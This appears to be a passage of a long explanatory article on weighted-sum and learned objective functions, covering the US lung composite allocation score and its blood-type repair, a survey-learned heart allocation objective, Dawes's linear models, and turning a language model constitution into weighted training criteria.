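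For pinch detection, Khan and colleagues trained the system on 30 past designs and 8 expert rules, each of which ranked the designs differently. They also added a term for outputs that classify cases, such as a detector's output on whether something is in the way. The term is an F_β score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the detector detects. The learned number β sets the balance between the two.

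They then applied the system to 7 product variants and compared its settings with those of human experts on 4 quality metrics. According to the 2022 version, the system matched or beat the experts on every metric for 6 of the 7 variants. Three experts who reviewed the results considered them competitive with manual work. These results are good evidence that the learned objective was useful in a real engineering process, although the comparison doesn't show whether a simpler sum or a flexible model would have done as well. The researchers still want a human to check each solution, because a new variant may have requirements that the past designs did not cover.

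The three experts judged the settings the optimiser produced. No test in the 2022 version measured whether an expert could find a fault by reading the objective itself, and the abstract of the 2025 version mentions no such test. The team could have changed a bound, reversed a direction or left out an important output, then counted how many experts noticed. The team's argument that separate, bounded terms help experts validate the function is plausible but untested.

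A robotics experiment in *How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for caution. An expert tuning a robot arm to push a block to a target wrote a cost function with three terms, for the time taken, the distance from the target and abrupt sideways movement, and weighted them 0.1, 1 and 1. The terms had no upper limit, but the function was a short weighted sum that the expert could easily read. When the expert then chose between pairs of real pushes, the choices showed much less concern for time than these weights implied, and the team changed the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11. The weight on abrupt sideways movement, relative to the weight on time, rose from 10 to about 314.

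Even the revised function failed to match some of the expert's choices, though rarely for the pushes with the lowest costs. The team then trained a Gaussian process on all of the choices. It matched them better than the handwritten sum did, partly because it had been trained on them. Comparing the two functions also showed that the expert's sum had no term penalising a large correction at the end of a push. One push, in which the robot moved slowly and then needed such a correction, had a fairly low cost in the expert's sum but a high cost in the Gaussian process.

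## The United States lung allocation score

When donor lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the compatible patients on the waiting list by a weighted sum of nine bounded terms, and the lungs should go to the patients in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for allocating organs, approved this composite allocation score in December 2021 and put it into effect on 9 March 2023.

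The old rules sorted candidates into 36 classes by features such as distance and blood type, and ranked them only within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for OPTN's board, gives the example of a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor, just outside the 250-mile boundary. That patient could not rank above a healthier one at 249 miles, however urgent the case, whereas in a weighted sum great urgency can make up for a few extra miles.

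### Nine terms and a hundred points

Each term has a rating scale, which is its utility curve, and a weight, which is the most points it can give. These are the original weights:

| Term | What the rating scale scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant; each lost day adds more points as the days run out | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | Expected days alive in the first five years after a transplant; a straight line | 25 |
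| Blood type | Share of donors with incompatible blood; a steep curve | 5 |
| Antibodies | Share of donors ruled out by the candidate's antibodies; the same curve | 5 |
| Height | Share of donors of the wrong size; the same curve | 5 |
| Under 18 | All or nothing | 20 |
| Prior living donor | All or nothing | 5 |
| Travel efficiency | Cost of transport, estimated from distance | 5 |
| Proximity efficiency | Other burdens of distance; full points up to 45 nautical miles | 5 |
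| Total | | 100 |

The two survival scales have different shapes for ethical reasons. Miller and Alcorn treat survival after a transplant as a matter of utility, where every day counts the same, and survival on the waiting list as a matter of fairness. Someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances each day, while someone who can wait a hundred days loses one per cent.

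Miller and Alcorn give two values on the waiting list scale, about 1.907 points for 247 expected days and 0.44 points for 325. Both fit the formula

points = 25·(25ˣ − 1)/24

where x is the share of the year that the candidate is expected to lose. With this formula we can work out a typical score. In Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, the median adult candidate in 2023 could expect to live 329 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and the median for the five years after one was 1,430 days out of 1,825. Suppose that a candidate with both these values has type O blood, is waiting at the donor's own hospital, and has no antibodies or unusual height to rule out donors. Under the original rules, the score is

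0.39 (waiting list) + 19.59 (post-transplant) + 0.455 (blood type) + 10 (distance) = 30.43

The computer calculates a new score for every offer because the distance to the donor changes. It keeps four decimal places and breaks ties in favour of the person who has been on the list longer.

The expected days come from statistical models fitted to the records of past patients, so two of the readable terms depend on less readable models. The model for survival after a transplant is weak. Its C-statistic, roughly the share of patient pairs ranked correctly, is 59.3 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Some commenters on the proposal wanted a lower weight for post-transplant survival because its predictions are less reliable than those for the waiting list, but the committee of transplant specialists that designed the score kept the two weights equal.

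### Where the weights came from

OPTN first asked what weights the old rules implied. In a revealed preference analysis, researchers fitted a points formula to the order in which the old system had ranked real candidates, and proximity received 81 per cent of the weight. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, cautions that this figure compares a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81 per cent.

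OPTN then asked the public to compare the goals, using the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A participant takes the goals two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If the answers were perfectly consistent, each would equal the ratio of the two goals' weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Answers are rarely that consistent, so the method computes weights whose ratios are close to them.

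Suppose that a participant rates access for children at 2 against survival and at 4 against efficiency, and rates survival at 3 against efficiency. Consistency would require a 6 in place of the 4. With three goals, the method amounts to taking the geometric mean of each goal's ratings, counting 1 for the goal against itself:

- children: (1 · 2 · 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- survival: (1/2 · 1 · 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
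- efficiency: (1/4 · 1/3 · 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

The exercise drew 196 participants, of whom 44 per cent worked in transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients. They spent an average of eight minutes on it. The groups disagreed on some points, such as the priority of prior living donors, which staff of organ recovery organisations ranked first and every other group ranked last or second to last. The community column below weights six groups equally, and its figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

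| Goal | Old rules, revealed (%) | Community (%) | Weight adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | 3 | 19 | 25 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Prior living donor | none | 11 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 10 |

The process has a weakness that Morton sees in any question about importance, where the answer means little until someone fixes the range. Participants judged the importance of surviving the first year after a transplant. The committee later extended the term to five years, partly because participants had complained that one year was too short. About 90 per cent of recipients survive the first year, so five-year survival separates candidates much better, but nobody had compared the other goals with it. The public also never weighed blood type separately. It was part of "candidate biology",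 along with antibodies and height, and the committee split that category's 15 points equally among the three.

To inform the final choice, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, simulated lung allocation under different weights, using two years of donors and candidates. With the weights that OPTN adopted, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260. Doubling the weight on waiting list survival relative to post-transplant survival reduced them to 231, but equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The committee took the 10 points for efficiency from the community's answers, and gave prior donors fewer points than the community wanted because so few of them need a lung.

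The score is therefore only partly a learned objective. Statistical models supply the survival predictions, and people's judgments and past rankings informed the weights, but a committee chose the final numbers. Zilberstein and colleagues, by contrast, use an algorithm to fit the weights for heart transplants to a set of answers. The difference matters less for an audit than it might seem, because a reviewer examines curves and weights either way.

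### How type O candidates lost transplants

People with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs are compatible with every blood type. Under the old rules, lungs generally went first to candidates with the donor's blood type, which kept most type O lungs for type O candidates. The new score replaced that preference with the blood type term.

The term starts from x, the share of donors whose blood type is incompatible with the candidate's. As Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, describes, the original scale used a steep curve with a base of 100:

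rating = (100ˣ − 1)/99

For type O, x is 0.5002. Since 100 to the power of one half is 10, the rating is about 9/99, or 9.10 per cent. Multiplying this by the weight of 5 gives 0.455 points. Only a blood type incompatible with every donor would receive the full 5 points.

The committee chose the steep curve because finding a match is much harder for someone compatible with one donor in a hundred than for someone compatible with two, while the difference between being compatible with 97 and with 98 is trivial. That reasoning suits antibodies, which can rule out nearly every donor. But no blood type rules out much more than half of donors, so all four blood types were on the flat part of the curve.

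In the three months before the new score, type O candidates received 308 transplants, 45.8 per cent of the total. In the three months after, they received 276, or 35.4 per cent, although they still made up about half of the candidates. Transplants for every other blood type increased. The share of type O lungs that went to type O recipients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent.

Type O candidates also waited longer, and by the time of their transplants they had more urgency points than other recipients. The difference had not been significant when they joined the list, which suggests that they became sicker while they waited.

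The simulations had predicted the opposite, a rise in the type O share of transplants from 45.6 per cent to between 51.1 and 51.4 per cent (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*). After the first monitoring report, in July 2023, SRTR staff found that their program had let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the simulated type O recipients had received incompatible lungs.

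### Written weight and effective weight

The rating scale would have helped a reader notice this in advance, but the table of weights would not, since it gives blood type the same 5 points as antibodies and height. Miller and Alcorn told the board in 2021 that the scale would never award the full points for blood type, and that type O candidates would get less than half of them. They presented this as a consequence of putting the three biological terms on a common curve.

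Converting points into days makes the problem easier to see. Type O was worth 0.41 points more than type A. On the waiting list scale, a type A candidate with 300 expected days had the same advantage over a type O candidate with 329. A doctor asked whether a difference of 29 days should cancel out the handicap of having half as many possible donors might well have objected. (The actual ratio is a little smaller, since type A candidates can use 86 per cent of donors and type O candidates 50.)

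People who build composite indicators, such as university league tables, have studied this gap between a written weight and a term's real influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, in *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?* (2013), measure the influence of a term by the share of the variation in the total that it can explain by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[U | uᵢ]) / Var(U)

Here E[U | uᵢ] is the average total among options with a given score on term i. They applied the measure to six indicators and found that a term's declared importance was often very different from its real influence. If the terms are uncorrelated, a term's influence is proportional to the variance of its weighted score, wᵢ·uᵢ.

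Lyden and colleagues' candidate data allow a rough calculation for two of the lung terms, assuming that post-transplant points rise linearly from 0 at zero days to 25 at five years.

| Term | Written weight | Standard deviation among candidates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type, original scale | 5 | 0.19 |
| Blood type, scale since September 2023 | 5 | 2.22 |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | 1.36 |

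Post-transplant survival has a weight of 25, five times the weight of blood type. Under the original scale, its variance was about 49 times that of blood type. Under the present scale, blood type has almost three times the variance of post-transplant survival, though its weight is still a fifth as large. Waiting list survival also has a weight of 25, but the median candidate gets only 0.39 points for it, while a candidate expected to survive 30 days on the waiting list gets about 19.

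Variance has limits as a guide, though. Few children need lungs, and living donors who later need a lung are extremely rare, so both terms explain almost none of the variation across the whole list. Yet a child's 20 points can still decide who gets the lungs. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017), Becker and colleagues search for the weights that would bring each term's influence closest to its intended importance, which here would mean giving the rarest groups enormous weights. A reviewer of an allocation score would do better to look at the points that separate candidates competing for the same organ, and at how often those points change who comes first.

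Reading could also have exposed the faulty forecast. Swanner's table lists 2,751 donors from 2019, of whom 1,375, almost exactly half, had type O blood. Type O candidates can receive only type O lungs, so they could make up 51 per cent of transplants only if type O donors supplied more transplants each than other donors. Even a 50 per cent share would have required every type O lung to go to a type O candidate, though the rules had just removed the preference for doing so. A table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have shown the error directly.

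The size of the effect was harder to foresee because it depended on who was waiting, how sick they were and which offers their surgeons accepted, none of which appears in the score. The committee had considered a higher weight for blood type in 2021 and decided against it because of the simulations. But it included transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan, so the first report could show the decline after only three months of data.

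### The repair of September 2023

To give type O candidates 5 points on the old curve, OPTN would have had to raise the weight on blood type from 5 to about 55, or 37 per cent of the total after normalisation. The committee's leaders instead kept the weight at 5 and reviewed eleven new rating scales, using a corrected simulation and a reordering of recent offers.

The chosen scale divides each blood type's share of incompatible donors by type O's share, so that type O gets x = 1. It also uses a less steep curve than before, (25ˣ − 1)/24. The changes took effect on 27 September 2023.

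| Blood type | Incompatible donors (%) | Original points | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50.02 | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 38.28 | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 13.96 | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A type A candidate now ties with a type O candidate who has 329 expected days if the type A candidate has about 164. Before, the type A candidate needed 300. The committee also considered a straight line that gave type O the same 5 points, type A 1.40 and type B 3.83. Type O's lead over both would have been smaller, and the estimated median distance that lungs travelled would have been 467 nautical miles instead of 409.

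Because the terms were separate, OPTN could make the repair by replacing three numbers in its policy. It didn't have to refit the survival models or renegotiate the other weights, and the public consultation took two weeks. Only 16 candidates had individual biology score exceptions that the change might affect.

The repair made the scoring less consistent. Under the common curve, a candidate whose antibodies ruled out half of all donors got the same points as a type O candidate. Now the type O candidate gets 5 points and the other still gets about 0.45. The difference may be justified, since type O candidates also compete with candidates of other blood types for the lungs they can use. But the blood type scale no longer measures only how hard it is to find a compatible donor, so a reviewer who relied on the original explanation of the curve would misread it.

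Lyden and colleagues compared the periods before and after the repair, adjusting for differences between candidates. Before it, type O candidates received transplants at 40 per cent of the rate of similar type A candidates. Afterwards, they received them at 52 per cent of that earlier type A rate, an increase of 29 per cent. The rates for other blood types did not change significantly. The team also estimated that if the new points had applied from March 2023, type O candidates would have had about 58 more transplants and type A candidates about 48 fewer. There would have been about five fewer type O deaths and four more type A deaths, with the same number of deaths overall. The repair mainly moved transplants from one group to another because the supply of organs is fixed.

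The system as a whole seems to have worked well. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the death rate on the waiting list, including patients who became too sick for a transplant, was 29 per cent lower in the score's first year than before. Other changes in transplant medicine may have contributed, since this is a comparison over time.

The gap between blood types persists. In October 2025, OPTN (2025) gave its lung committee figures comparing the two years after the repair with the two years before the composite score. Transplant rates rose for every blood type, but least for type O. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for types O and B. Patients with other blood types still receive more type O lungs than under the old rules, and some of these patients are not especially urgent cases.

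This time the committee can't do much by changing the rating scale if the weight stays at 5 per cent. Type O already has the maximum rating, so the committee can widen its lead only by lowering the other types' ratings. When analysts optimised the scale for equal transplant rates, type A dropped to zero points and type O gained little. In new simulations with weights from 0 to 50 per cent, higher weights narrowed the gaps between blood types but did not close them, and total deaths on the waiting list did not increase. Redesigning the scale narrowed the gaps further. In 2021, the committee had heard that a weight above 10 per cent might overcompensate and leave types A and AB worse off than O and B.

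One committee member suggested a rule outside the sum that would give type O lungs to candidates with other blood types only if their scores passed a threshold. The committee noted that a large enough weight on blood type could have the same effect. It planned to propose new blood type priorities based on optimised simulations.

### More weight on distance in 2026

Before that plan led to a new scale, OPTN's board changed the weights because government analyses in October 2025 had linked the composite score to a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order. On 20 November 2025 the board voted, under an emergency procedure, to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15. The change took effect about six months later and was still open to public comment in July 2026.

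In OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, every other weight falls by the same proportion:

| Goal | 2023 weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.1666 |
| of which blood type | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.8889 |
| Prior living donor | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

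Neeraj Sinha objects in a comment that the board has diluted a protection for type O candidates that OPTN had only recently strengthened. This is true only relative to distance. The board cut the weights on blood type and waiting list survival both to 17/18 of their former values, so a type O candidate has the same advantage as before over a type A candidate at the same distance. How much the advantage has shrunk relative to distance depends on the new distance curve as well as the new weight, because the board also replaced the two distance scales with a single one.

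In the 2021 simulations, raising the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles and increased deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269 over two years. These results are a rough guide at best to the effects of the revised weights, because the simulations contained the blood type error and took the five points only from the two survival terms. OPTN expects the revised weights to shorten journeys and improve compliance, but not to end out-of-order allocation. According to several commenters, the lung committee unanimously opposed the change.

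Because the weights are public, critics can propose precise alternatives. Sinha wants the board to restore the old weights or, failing that, to take all five points from the priority for children, cutting it from 20 to 15. He also points out that no published analysis has modelled how the three changes since March 2023 together affect type O candidates. Those changes are the loss of priority for identical blood types, the repair and the new weight on distance.

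## A heart transplant objective learned from pairwise comparisons

The United States currently allocates donor hearts to adults using 68 priority tiers based on medical urgency, blood type and distance, with waiting time deciding the order within each tier. OPTN is considering a composite score for hearts like the one it uses for lungs. Zilberstein and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina, propose a computer-optimised policy. To learn its objective, they ask people which results they want from the whole system, not which patient should come first.

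### Choosing patients or choosing results

Surveys on organ allocation usually ask people to compare two patients, or two characteristics of patients. The answers produce a rule for ranking patients, which is already a policy. If the answers give urgency 25 points, a computer can apply the rule, but it can't work out whether 30 points would be better, because nobody has said what the points should achieve. Maximising the total points of everyone who gets a heart wouldn't solve this, because the points describe the patients and not what happens to them. Participants also have to guess how their points will affect thousands of patients and donors, which even the designers of the lung score misjudged.

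Zilberstein and colleagues instead have people compare two sets of results, such as one with fewer deaths on the waiting list and one with more years of life gained per heart. A function learned from their answers can score any set of results. Since a simulator can estimate the results of any policy, a computer can search for the policy with the highest score.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes an early case of the same division of labour. In 1974 the Denver police wanted hollow-point bullets, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had policymakers name their goals, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers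 weighted the goals equally. Using the weighted sum, they found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

Some moral views, though, are not about results. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Some held patients' past conduct against them, and some thought it unfair to use certain characteristics at all. An objective made of system-wide averages and rates cannot include such views unless someone adds them as another term or a constraint.

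### The six outcomes

Clinical experts helped choose six outcomes. Each outcome's score rises linearly from 0 at the worst end of its range to 1 at the best.

| Outcome | Worst to best |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart, compared with staying on the list | 5 to 22 |
| One-year survival among listed patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% |
| Share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% |
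| Transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities | 20% to 80% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match (type O blood or many antibodies) | 20% to 80% |
| Average distance from donor to recipient | 1,000 miles to 0 |

In a sample question, Option B beats Option A on years gained (10.4 to 9.7), survival (67.4 to 53.5 per cent), distance, and transplants for hard-to-match patients. Option A has higher transplant rates overall and for distressed communities. The screen also converts rates into yearly numbers, such as 692 fewer deaths. Participants choose A, B or "too close to call".

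### How the algorithm finds the weights

The algorithm starts with a cutting-plane phase. At first, any six non-negative weights that add up to 1 are possible. The algorithm takes a point near the middle of the possible region, initially one sixth for each weight, and constructs two sets of results that would tie under those weights. The two sets differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. If the participant prefers either one, the answer removes roughly half of the region. An answer of "too close to call" leaves only a thin slice. This phase lasts at most 30 questions.

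Cutting planes usually work quickly, but they can stall when high precision is needed, and nobody has proved a limit on the number of questions. The algorithm therefore switches to sieving, which has such a limit. Sieving uses weights whose squares add up to 1, so that the list of weights, seen as an arrow, has a length of 1. Among sets of scores that also have length 1, the one that a person likes best is identical to that person's weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the scores (0.8, 0.6) give a total of 1, while (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.96 and (1, 0) gives 0.8. Finding the favourite set of scores therefore reveals the weights. The steps are as follows:

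1. List millions of candidate sets of scores, spaced closely enough that one must lie near the true weights. Take the best candidate under the current estimate as the favourite, and discard those that cannot beat it under any weights still possible.
2. Draw a small random sample, add the favourite, and have the participant sort them through pairwise comparisons. The winner becomes the new favourite.
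3. Use the sorted order to discard more candidates without asking anything. If the participant ranks a above b and b above c, then a − b and b − c both have totals of at least zero, and so does p·(a − b) + q·(b − c) for any non-negative p and q. If the favourite minus some candidate is at least as large as such a combination on every term, the candidate cannot win.
4. Repeat until only a few candidates remain, then compare those directly.

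The sieving method comes from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), by Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, who proved that each round removes at least half the candidates on average. Wrong answers can do more damage here than in a single comparison, because p and q multiply the errors. Zilberstein and colleagues limit the damage by capping the sum of the multipliers at 4.

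Switching between the two normalisations can multiply the error by up to √d, where d is the number of terms. Six equal weights of one sixth have a length of 0.41, so scaling them to length 1 multiplies them, and any error in them, by √6, or about 2.45. If one term has all the weight, the length is already 1 and nothing changes. To guarantee the team's target error of at most 0.05 at length 1, the cutting planes have to shrink the region to a width of about 0.02 before the algorithm can stop without sieving.

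### How many questions it takes

Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q sets of weights. Pinning down d weights to within ε means distinguishing roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) sets, so every method needs a number of questions at least proportional to

d·log(1/ε)

For six terms and an error of 0.05, this is about 14 questions, ignoring constant factors. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, come close to the limit with a binary search that needs on the order of d·log(√d/ε) questions if the answers contain no errors. The guarantee for the two-phase algorithm is weaker. Its expected number of questions is at most on the order of

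d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε))

plus the 30 for the cutting planes. In simulations with six terms, however, it needed almost as few questions as the binary search, and its error was 30 per cent lower when the answers were noisy.

These counts assume that the algorithm chooses the questions. Ge and colleagues prove that existing records of choices, however numerous, may never reveal the weights. If one option in every pair is better on everything, any weights predict the same answers. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid such pairs by comparing different score vectors of equal magnitude, which always involve a trade-off.

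Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that without an assumption such as linearity, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of goals. They consider monotone utilities, for which more of any goal never makes things worse. In their proof, two people each have a private list of acceptable results. Every possible entry does equally well on exactly half of the goals and scores zero on the rest, so there are 20 possible entries for six goals and 184,756 for twenty. To find results that both people accept, a computer has to determine whether the lists overlap. Computer scientists had already shown that this requires communication proportional to the number of possible entries. An answer to a three-way question carries at most 1.58 bits, so the number of questions must grow exponentially too.

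The proof shows that an elicitation method must assume more than monotonicity to work for every possible user with many goals. It is not evidence that people's trade-offs are constant. It assumes that people have all-or-nothing preferences and that the computer has to find an exact optimum, although an approximate one would be enough in practice. With six goals, one could solve the proof's example by asking each person about all 20 entries. There are also many kinds of utility function between linear and arbitrary ones, including sums of curves.

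### What 26 people wanted

The team sent its survey to academic communities. Of the 48 people who started, 22 quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the team excluded them. The 26 who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, averaging 39.8. More than half had doctorates. The published demographics don't show whether any were transplant patients or doctors, so the weights are better evidence that the method works than of what Americans want.

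The last column below uses the ranges given earlier to convert the average weights into trade-offs, which an expert can judge more easily than the weights.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Change worth one more year of life per heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 3.9 percentage points |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
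| Distressed communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 | about 540 miles |

The participants disagreed widely, especially about hard-to-match patients. The team averaged their weights, which maximises the participants' average utility. As with Khan and colleagues' sampled functions, the result depends on how each set of weights is scaled before averaging. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another weights all six outcomes equally. If each person's weights add up to 1, the mean weight on years of life is 0.58. If each person's weights are instead scaled to length 1, as the team describes its method, and the mean is then rescaled to add up to 1, the weight is 0.41. Scaling to length 1 gives more influence to people who spread their weights across outcomes, and participants should have a say in whether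 that is fair.

To test the weights, the team asked each participant ten more randomly chosen questions. The learned objective predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80.0 per cent when "too close to call" answers are excluded. The second figure rises to 93.6 per cent if a wrong prediction counts as correct whenever the two totals differ by no more than 0.1. That allowance is generous, because current policy and the best possible one differ by only 0.158 in the team's later simulations. Nobody answered the same question twice, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from inconsistent answers and how many from the linear form.

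Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The team gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, two of them small (GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters), and had them predict the test answers. Without the weighted sum's prediction, the models were right 64.6 to 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent for the sum. They improved when they were also given the sum's prediction, but the best result was 79.2 per cent, four fewer correct answers out of 130 than the sum. Fitting curved terms to the same answers would have tested linearity more directly than this comparison did.

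### What the optimised policy achieved

The team simulated 2019 heart allocation from historical records. For January to March, it computed the allocation that scored highest in hindsight, then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions using only the information available at the time. It tested the resulting policy on April to December. The greedy policy in the table gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years from it.

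| Result | Current policy | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
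| Total score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's total divided by the total achievable with perfect foresight. Both totals are calculated with the learned objective, so a ratio of 0.95 shows that the optimised policy came close to the best possible score on that objective, but not that the objective is right. No participant compared the optimised policy's results with those of current policy. The years of life are predictions from a statistical model, and the greedy and optimised policies both use such predictions to choose patients, so errors in the model could make these policies look better than they are.

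The ratios also depend on where the scales start, because the totals are on an interval scale. The published totals match the weights and ranges if distance runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Correcting the range to 0 to 1 adds 0.04 to every total and raises the ratio for current policy from 0.66 to 0.69. If the survival range also started at 0 instead of 50 per cent, with the trade-offs unchanged, the ratio would be about 0.80. The starting points don't affect the share of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight that a policy closes. The optimised policy closes 84 per cent of this gap and the greedy policy 77 per cent.

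About nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain over current policy comes from years of life. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, had already found current policy considerably worse than the greedy rule, which needs no survey. The optimised policy beats current policy on everything except distance, so people with very different weights would prefer it, much as in the Denver case. The survey matters more for choosing between the greedy and optimised policies, where the learned weights favour giving up a little life expectancy for more transplants among both disadvantaged groups.

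A reviewer can read this objective but not the neural network that optimizes it. From the lung score, a reviewer can see why one patient ranks above another, but not which overall results the score should produce.

### Simple sums and constant trade-offs

Dawes makes the classic case for simple linear models. In one of his examples, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures, such as test scores and college grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the standardised measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for fitted weights on new data. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to measure and at knowing which direction is better, but bad at combining the measurements. In another of his examples, an equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.97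 with ij + jk + ik, a quantity defined entirely by products.

This supports using a sum to predict people's answers more than it supports using one for optimisation. A sum can fit most cases well and still fail at the extremes that an optimiser selects. The product formula gives 0.2 for levels of (1, 0.2, 0) and about 0.37 for levels of (0.35, 0.35, 0.35), but the equally weighted sum ranks the first set higher, by 1.2 to 1.05.

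Dawes also found that the exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. But he limits this finding to measures that are not negatively correlated, and the goals of an allocation system often conflict. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero.

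The strongest objection to the heart objective is that its trade-offs are constant. One more year of life per heart is worth 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list, whether survival falls from 54 to 50 per cent or from 99 to 95. The objective also gives every mile between 0 and 1,000 the same weight, although hearts usually travel by road for less than 100 miles and by air beyond that, and last less than four hours outside the body.

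Ten of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some counted only whether a patient had any dependents, and others counted waiting time only from about five years, when they thought the danger of staying on dialysis became serious. These were judgments about individual kidney patients, so they don't prove that people would apply thresholds to national results. Zilberstein and colleagues recognise this possibility in their instructions to the language models, which list thresholds and diminishing returns among the things that the linear model cannot capture.

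Diminishing returns to survival could distort the weights even though survival barely differs between the simulated policies. In the algorithm's first questions, about 70 per cent of patients without a transplant survive the year, and in the sample question the rates are 53.5 and 67.4 per cent. Under the simulated policies, the rate is always about 87 per cent. People who care most about survival when it is low would give it more weight in the survey than they would at 87 per cent.

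Designers could fix part of this without asking more questions. Ge and colleagues' result applies to weights on any known curves with scores between 0 and 1, so experts could agree on a curve for survival or distance before the survey starts. If designers instead learned the curves from the answers, and each of the six curves had three straight segments, they would have to learn 18 weights instead of 6. Under a bound like Ge and colleagues', that would take more than three times as many questions, in a survey that almost half of the participants already abandoned.

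## A language model constitution turned into weighted criteria

Six outcomes were enough to describe a heart allocation policy, but a chatbot's answers can go wrong in hundreds of ways. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its language model Claude, a long document explaining how it wants Claude to behave and why. Developers usually apply such a document by having a model judge which of several answers best fits the principles and then training on those judgments, which hides the trade-offs between principles. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution into 329 separately scored criteria and fitted a weighted sum to 89 of them. They then changed some of the weights and trained three models on the results.

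The basic design dates from 2023, when Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model rate answers from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and added length as a fourteenth. They fitted the weights to preferences between answers by logistic regression. In one test, they used the weighted sum to pick the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random answer from the same 16. Claude preferred the pick 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when the pick came from a conventional preference model built on the same language model and trained on the same data. Much of the gain came from asking a language model for ratings, since picking by its helpfulness rating alone reached 71 per cent.

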